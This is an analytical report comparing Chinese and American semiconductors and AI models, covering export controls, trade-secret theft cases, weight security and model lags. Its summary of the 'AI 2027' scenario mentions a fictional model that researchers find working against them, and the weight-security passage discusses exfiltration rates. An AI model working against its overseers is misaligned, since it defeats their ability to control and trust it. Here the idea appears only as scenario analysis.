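Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that factories are testing them for 28-nanometre chips, which TSMC began making in 2011. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130.

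Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype earlier that year. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. As of August 2026, it had not produced any, according to James.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented its own EUV light source, which it said had 90% Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts, while ASML needed about 250 watts before its machines were fast enough for mass production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* judged it years from viability. Langdao Silex promised a commercial product in three to five years, but a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. The experts quoted in *China talks up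 EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions were pointless.

ASML took 13 years to get from research machines to mass production. If a follower needs 70% of the innovator's time, as in Mansfield's sample, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to mass production in about 2034. Export controls may well delay it further.

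### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are as follows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| In H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in thousand trillion low-precision operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
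| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei will therefore produce just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's AI chip output to Huawei, which implies a Chinese total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's total excludes the processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so China is further behind the US than it is behind Nvidia.

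The Ascend looks better on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory. Some AI tasks depend more on this than on arithmetic. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, although the Ascend's price is Epoch AI's guess.

Memory supply limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. Rhodium Group calculates that SMIC could make enough silicon for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 even with poor yields and only a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity, and for more than 6 million with a 50% yield and half the capacity. But of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, only about 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on smuggled HBM or on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before Washington restricted it. A teardown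 of the Ascend 910C also found foreign silicon, made by TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company despite the controls.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects China to narrow the memory gap to a factor of 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's chips will have improved so much by then that they do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. If Huawei added smuggled HBM equal to ten times its Chinese supply, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

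These forecasts predate Huawei's latest plans. In September 2026, the company moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, it will match Nvidia's H100 more than four years after that chip began shipping. An earlier launch helps customers who get the chips, but it does not increase the supply of memory.

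Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system with 8,192 is due by the end of 2026. This approach works well if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge the largest systems. CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing. Rhodium Group expects China to have ample electricity for data centres in 2030, so the country should be able to supply the extra energy.

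The company's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits to fit more transistors in the same space. It is starting with phone processors in 2026 and plans to extend the method to the Ascend line in 2030. Phones come first because a stack works only if both pieces do, which makes low yields much worse. Based on the yield formula, stacking would reduce the yield of a phone processor from 70% to 49%, and that of an 800-square-millimetre chip from 12% to less than 2%. Nvidia is expected to stack circuits in 2028, using a process that fits about twice as many transistors in each layer.

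### Total compute in each country

In April 2025 the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Rhodium Group. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total by the end of that year.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. That puts the Chinese total at roughly 2 million, less than half of the about 5 million that Epoch AI attributes to Google alone. The number smuggled could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the Chinese total is also uncertain. That total probably leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

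### Export controls since 2022

- **October 2022.** Washington banned sales to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which dated from 2020, and restricted the equipment for making advanced chips.
- **2023.** Japan and the Netherlands restricted more of their chipmaking machines. In October Washington also banned the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule.
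- **December 2024.** Washington restricted sales of HBM.
- **January 2025.** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- **December 2025.** President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip then approved for China. In May 2026 American officials cleared sales to ten Chinese firms, but Forkast reported that the deals stalled because Beijing had not approved them.
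- **November 2026.** The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

The latest rule closes a large gap in the controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but let them rent those chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s,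 compared with the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

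Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them also said the rule could delay the next large model from Z.AI, another Beijing company, until early 2027 or later. Moonshot may not lose all access, because Washington can grant licences and some data centres may evade the rule. If the interval did double, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

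### DeepSeek V4 on Chinese chips

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released V4, its latest family of large language models, in April 2026. Its technical report describes a way of dividing the model among many processors, which DeepSeek says it checked on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) presents this as a break with Chinese developers' almost exclusive reliance on Nvidia's CUDA software. Processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese firms could run V4 on the day it came out. TrendForce reported that only Nvidia's chips had previously been able to run a new model on its release day, and that other chips usually took months. DeepSeek had helped by giving Huawei a copy of V4 several weeks early.

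Running a finished model (inference) is easier than training one. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Tom's Hardware blamed unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had also trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, in breach of the export controls.

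Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. A team led by Huawei later said it had used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the shorter stage that refines a model after its main training. The team did not report how long the work took or how well the resulting model performed. V4 is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for inference, but there is no comparable evidence yet for training a frontier model from scratch.

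### Do the controls slow China down or speed up its substitutes?

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's difficulties show the controls are working. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. DeepSeek has also repeatedly said that compute is its biggest constraint.

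Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that restricting sales gives China a reason to build a complete industry of its own. According to *Part 2*, from the newsletter aiproem, V4 makes this argument look stronger. Sales figures support it too. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Rhodium Group found that China's five largest chip-tool makers had grown by 36% a year since mid-2024, while the leading foreign firms' sales in China had shrunk by 3% a year. Wider use should also improve Huawei's software, because customers find its faults.

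Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. It also seems willing to keep American chips out even when Washington would allow their sale. McGuire considers China's refusal of an earlier Nvidia chip a bargaining tactic. If he is wrong and Beijing is protecting Huawei's market, looser controls would reduce Chinese investment in substitutes less than the critics expect.

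Both effects are real, but so far the restraint has been much larger. Huawei has taken much of Nvidia's market in China but has not come close to replacing the compute Nvidia could have supplied, and SMIC is further behind TSMC than it was in 2022. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is less than Nvidia's output in 2026. The critics' argument becomes stronger in the 2030s, when China may have its own EUV machines and enough HBM, which would leave the US with much less to withhold.

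## What trade-secret theft has contributed

A company has more reason to steal a technology it cannot buy, such as the newest chips. American companies and prosecutors have accused Chinese firms of theft for more than twenty years, and courts have upheld some of the accusations. How much the thieves gained is harder to establish, because a thief may learn little even from a theft that does the victim great harm.

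### Four cases from the courts

**Cisco and Huawei.** In January 2003 Cisco sued Huawei in Texas over routers, the machines that direct traffic on the internet. Cisco alleged that Huawei had copied parts of its router software, manuals and help screens, and pointed out that the two companies' software shared some bugs. Huawei conceded that a small amount of Cisco's code had got into its products, but said it had come through a third party. In June the judge barred Huawei from using the disputed material until the trial. Huawei withdrew the products and changed them, a neutral expert reviewed the code, and Cisco dropped the case in July 2004, before it went to trial.

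No court decided whether Huawei had stolen anything from Cisco. In 2012 Cisco published part of an expert's report, which concluded that Huawei had copied one routine electronically, down to the comments and spacing. Huawei was already selling the routers when Cisco sued, and the copying probably saved it some work. But Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment mainly through mobile networks, in which Cisco was never a major supplier.

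In a laboratory near Seattle, T-Mobile used a robot called Tappy to find faults in phones by tapping their screens as a human finger would, for hours on end. Huawei supplied phones to T-Mobile, so its engineers were allowed to use the robot. In 2013 one engineer took part of the robot's arm away in a laptop bag and brought it back the next day. T-Mobile sued, and in 2017 a jury found that Huawei had misappropriated its trade secrets and broken its supply contract. The jury awarded $4.8 million for the broken contract but nothing for the trade secrets, and it did not find the misappropriation wilful and malicious.

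In 2019, American prosecutors brought criminal charges over the same events. They alleged that Huawei's headquarters wanted the information for its own robot, and that the company had offered staff bonuses for confidential information about competitors. Huawei pleaded not guilty. The robot was for testing Huawei's own phones, so no competing product went on sale.

**Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua.** Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company founded in 2016 to make DRAM, the main memory in computers. It had no DRAM technology, so it paid UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to develop some. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the American memory maker, and one of them brought more than 900 confidential files with him. American prosecutors alleged that the secrets were worth up to $8.75 billion.

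The US government put Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, before it reached mass production. UMC withdrew from its project with Jinhua, American equipment suppliers pulled out their engineers, and the factory stalled. In 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to receiving a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine. Both companies later settled with Micron, and in February 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury.

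CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started with technology it had licensed from Qimonda, a bankrupt German company. Theft may have helped later. In 2025, a South Korean court convicted a former Samsung manager of leaking memory technology to CXMT.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to court records cited in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he had uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together in a data centre. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim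 that the company's documents showed plans to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China.

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government. The jury took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He let the theft convictions stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

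Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). There is no public sign that Zhisuan ever finished a product.

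Huawei's routers are the only one of the four cases in which disputed material ended up in a product on sale. But court cases include only detected thefts, and clumsy thieves are easier to catch. Some victims also keep quiet because they want to keep doing business in China. A fifth case shows that theft can help a major company without closing the gap. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets. SMIC paid $200 million and gave TSMC some of its shares, and thirteen years later it was still about four years behind TSMC.

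### American spying on Huawei

In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. They relied on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The agency had read executives' emails and, according to *Der Spiegel*, obtained the source code of some products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei was working for the Chinese military and to spy on other countries through the Huawei equipment they had bought.

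The White House replied that the United States does not pass such information to American companies to make them more competitive. No American product is known to have come out of the operation. Like Operation Aurora, the break-in that Google disclosed in 2010, it therefore looks more like intelligence gathering than an attempt to copy a product.

The United States stole technology for commercial purposes when it was the follower. American industrial spies toured Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, looking for new machines and for workers who could run and maintain them, according to a history quoted in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017). They needed the workers because, even then, the machines were of limited use without them.

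### What East Germany gained from its spies

The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson could measure how theft affected a whole economy because the foreign intelligence records of the Stasi, East Germany's spy agency, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Their study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), covers reports that informants in the West sent the agency between 1970 and 1989. The Stasi had tagged each report with keywords such as "microelectronics". Glitz and Meyersson used these to match 151,627 reports to 16 industries, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

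They then compared the reports with each industry's total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labour and equipment used. In simplified form, they estimated

change in log(W/E) over three years = β × (reports received / output) + other factors

where W and E are productivity in the West German and East German versions of an industry. The other factors include the size of the gap at the start and each side's patents. The estimate of β was −0.049. One extra report per million euros of output was therefore followed by a fall of about 5% in West Germany's productivity relative to East Germany's. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of reports narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

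Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version of the study put West German productivity at 2.9 times East Germany's in 1989. Together, these figures imply that spying raised East Germany from roughly 30% of the West German level to 35%, which still left it far behind. The return on spending was large. The American Economic Association puts the gain at about 10 billion euros a year, while the foreign intelligence service's operating budget was only tens of millions of marks.

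Spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson checked for this by using only informants who were already in place in 1970, and separately by looking at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. The informants' reports also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using them.

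Sixteen industries is a small sample, however, so in the online appendix Glitz and Meyersson apply a stricter statistical test designed for small samples. The main result passes, with a 2.7% probability of arising by chance if espionage had no effect. When they measure changes over five years instead of three, the probability rises to 30%. Espionage probably helped, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

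Most of the benefit came from a few reports. The Stasi graded many of the reports it received for quality, and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". Espionage worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because its engineers there could understand what they received. Computers and electronics attracted the most spying by far, yet West German productivity in that sector rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Without spying, the ratio would have reached 6.6, according to the 2017 version.

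According to that version, industries that received more stolen information also went on to file fewer patents of their own. By its estimate, the loss of domestic research cancelled about a quarter of what espionage would otherwise have added to productivity. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson told *Science*, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop. In the same article, the historian Kristie Macrakis described how East Germany reverse-engineered IBM's leading mainframe computer of the 1960s but failed to keep up with advanced memory chips in the 1980s.

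China differs from East Germany in ways that could make theft either less or more useful to it. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) describes how East German agents penetrated West German universities, unions and companies, and how officials then distributed the results across a planned economy, which few countries could repeat. East Germany also had little access to Western trade, investment or training. China has had extensive access to all three since the 1990s, so stolen information adds less to what its firms can learn legally. But Chinese engineers are now close to the frontier in many industries, where Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage brings the largest gains. China has also greatly expanded its own research, so there is no sign of theft replacing it as it did in East Germany.

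### Why plans for a fighter jet are not enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that stealing their designs is much less useful than it used to be. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

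"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that an imitator gains an advantage only if it can easily get the factories and skills needed to use a foreign design, and if the innovator's experience spreads easily. Both were true before the First World War. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship about three years later. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, even though China had far better access to foreign technology than Germany had and also used cyber espionage. In 2016 the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty in California to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft, including fighters.

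Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that stolen plans may be out of date and may not show how to make a material or fit the parts together. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slight error in the width of a cooling hole can destroy a jet engine. China had worked on this kind of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in the previous decade, he said, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

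Political scientists mostly objected that a country with enough determination will find a way. The Gillis replied that determination cannot replace decades of practice. The political scientist Robert Farley accepted their argument about the most advanced systems, but wrote in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that they had neglected the arms trade, through which much military technology spreads. He also noted that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else, a point the Gillis took up in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Gady suggested that China may not need to copy an aircraft carrier if it can sink one with much cheaper missiles. Mauro Gilli called this a valid objection, but pointed out that China was building carriers too.

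I think Farley's second point is the strongest of these in substance, because comparing a follower only with the leader doesn't show how far the follower has come.

China has since replaced the Russian engines in its J-20s with its own, which suggests that lacking that experience delayed China but did not stop it. Testimony published in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* similarly attributed China's earlier progress to improvements in its manufacturing, which let it use the foreign technology it bought or stole.

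The East German results are compatible with the Gillis' argument. Espionage raised productivity in ordinary industries but did not let East Germany catch up in the fastest-moving one.

### When the stolen file is the finished product

According to War on the Rocks, future American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors observed that know-how nobody can write down is hard to steal. But nearly everything needed to use an AI model is written down. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and suitable chips can use the model immediately, without knowing how its developers trained it.

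The theft of ordinary software provides a precedent. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel obtained control software from an employee of its American supplier, AMSC, and installed it in turbines instead of paying for it. The stolen code was ready to use, unlike the plans for a jet engine. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips have enough memory to run it. Copying it out of a data centre at 100 megabytes a second would take less than three hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

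A thief gets only one model, which becomes outdated. The lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, but if the thief cannot improve the model, the lag then grows by a month every month until the thief builds a better model or steals another. Serving millions of customers would also take far more than sixteen chips, and China is short of chips. The methods used to train the model are a separate secret. Some would fit in a few pages of notes, and an engineer who changes jobs can reproduce them from memory.

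American laboratories have more to lose from the theft of model weights than most of their Chinese rivals, many of which publish their weights for anyone to download. Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a commercially available one and is legally distinct from stealing weights.

### Known leaks and laboratory security

No theft of a leading American laboratory's weights by a foreign government has been publicly confirmed, but weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum the year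 before and taken details about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it built its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.

The research organisation RAND published the best-known security scale for model weights in 2024. RAND identified 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of protection.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
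|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that reaching security level 5 would take years more work and help from governments. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that a second person must approve some kinds of access. It designed them mainly against criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Outsiders can seldom check such claims because laboratories disclose few details about their security, partly to avoid helping attackers.

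### The theft in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows why a stolen model could matter more than a stolen blueprint. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own AI research. Its security can stop criminal syndicates but not a determined state. In February 2027, Chinese agents use an insider's access to copy the weights of its latest model, Agent-2, in pieces from many servers at once. The American government responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, which largely withstands them.

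A stolen jet design gives the follower a single advance, if its engineers can build the jet. A stolen AI model that can do research could also speed up the follower's later progress. AI 2027 estimates that stealing even Agent-1, OpenBrain's earlier and weaker model, would let China do AI research nearly 50% faster. That figure is a guess about a fictional system, and the gain would depend on having enough chips to run the model and carry out the experiments it proposed. In the scenario, China also has less compute, and the theft does not put it ahead. Later in 2027 it trails by about two months, and some American officials cite the short American lead as a reason not to pause OpenBrain's newest model, even after researchers find signs that it is working against them.

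## Language models from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American language models without any publicly known theft of weights. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then write, translate or answer questions. Between 2020 and 2024, the San Francisco company OpenAI led the field with four releases. How long Chinese developers took to catch up with these releases depends on what counts as a match.

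| OpenAI's release | Chinese counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | PanGu-α, April 2021 (similar size, much less training) | 11 months |
| | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 (similar size and training) | 16 months |
| | GLM-130B, August 2022 (probably better) | 26 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Ernie Bot, March 2023 (invited users only) | 3½ months |
| | Ernie Bot, August 2023 (general public) | 9 months |
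| GPT-4, March 2023 | ERNIE 4.0, October 2023 (by Baidu's own account) | 7 months |
| | Yi-Large, May 2024 (in blind votes by users) | 14 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The lag was much shorter for o1 than for GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published far more about GPT-3.

### GPT-3 and the Chinese models of 2021

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model. Given a few examples of a task, it could often do the task without further training. OpenAI explained the design in a paper but did not release the weights. It sold access to the model, though not in China. Ding and Xiao (2023) found in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that these restrictions made Chinese observers worry that their country would miss out on the new technology.

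Huawei, Peking University and their partners released PanGu-α, a model similar in size to GPT-3, 11 months after GPT-3. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) credits GPT-3 as an inspiration for the design, and the team borrowed GPT-3's method of scoring web pages to filter out bad ones. They trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend processors. But they stopped training the largest version, which had 207 billion parameters, after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. PanGu-α therefore got just over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and was almost certainly weaker. Ding and Xiao cite it as a model that suffered from a shortage of compute. It was released a year and a half before the American controls on AI chips.

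In June 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* introduced it as the largest language model in the world. Ding and Xiao think people overstated its importance. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter one. That model also used only some of its parameters for each word, so having ten times as many as GPT-3 did not make it ten times as capable.

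Baidu took a different approach the following month. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes a model with only 10 billion parameters that learned from a database of facts as well as ordinary text, because its developers thought plain text was not enough. The English version set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But Baidu had trained it further for those tests, and GPT-3 was remarkable mainly because it often didn't need such training.

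Yuan 1.0, which the server maker Inspur released in October 2021, was probably the first Chinese model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3. It had 245 billion parameters and used 12% more training compute than GPT-3. Baidu followed in December with a 260-billion-parameter model. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) reports that Baidu's model scored 30.4 on a test of Chinese reading comprehension, compared with 27.4 for Yuan 1.0 and 10.4 for a 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α.

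Sixteen months was within the range for Western companies. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, finished a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, while Meta took about two years to match GPT-3.

### What slowed the followers and what helped them

In 2022, Ben Cottier carried out case studies of nine models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* to investigate how other developers caught up with GPT-3. He did not examine leaks or espionage because they did not seem to have played a part.

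The biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was the cost of compute. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on compute altogether, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final training run of its equivalent, OPT-175B, and about $6 million on compute altogether. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. In an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Expertise was the second-biggest obstacle, because few people had trained models of that size and knew what to do when a run went wrong.

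Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped followers up. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but until they learned of GPT-3 they weren't convinced that a much larger model would be so much more useful. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, though it could have been between one and 18 months.

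Free computing time came second. The state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen supplied some of the computing for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and helped to develop PanGu-α. Free software came third. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a model among many chips, and Meta used it for OPT-175B. Huawei's MindSpore did the same job for PanGu-α. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which developers release code, data and smaller models that make it easier for others to build a large model whose own weights remain secret.

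Each of these releases saved imitators only a little compute or time. Cottier estimates that publishing the exact training settings for a model like GPT-3 saves an imitator about 8% of the compute. A lack of ready-made code delayed Meta by perhaps two weeks and the volunteer group EleutherAI by two months.

Cottier doubts that parallel invention played a large part. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published its work, anyone else would have needed about six more months to build a model as good as GPT-3 or to discover the scaling laws behind it. Many of his figures are, as he says, educated guesses. His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable, and it fits the Chinese models, since PanGu-α had the design, the data and the size but not enough compute.

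He also expected the leading laboratories to publish less. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size, its training data or the hardware it had used.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to hold a conversation, using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI had published the method earlier that year, and Chinese companies had models of about the right size to apply it to. Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023. The demonstrations were prerecorded, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to its first users five days after Baidu's presentation.

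Most people in China had to wait until 31 August to use Ernie Bot, which was among the first eight chatbots to get government approval. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to heavy regulation. Censorship had protected Baidu's search engine from Google, but the government's wish to control chatbot output delayed Ernie Bot. Baidu probably lost few customers at home as a result, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

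The first Chinese match for GPT-4 is harder to date. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in October 2023 that ERNIE 4.0 was in no way inferior to it, but a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence. In May 2024, Yi-Large, a model from Kai-Fu Lee's Beijing start-up 01.AI, overtook the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes measure which answers people prefer, and those are not always the correct ones. OpenAI had also improved GPT-4 several times by then, so Yi-Large had matched a 14-month-old version.

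Meta released some of what OpenAI now withheld. Anyone could download and modify its Llama family of open-weight models, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on them. 01.AI's first model, for instance, used Llama's architecture, though the company trained its own weights.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, often checking their steps and trying another approach when one fails.

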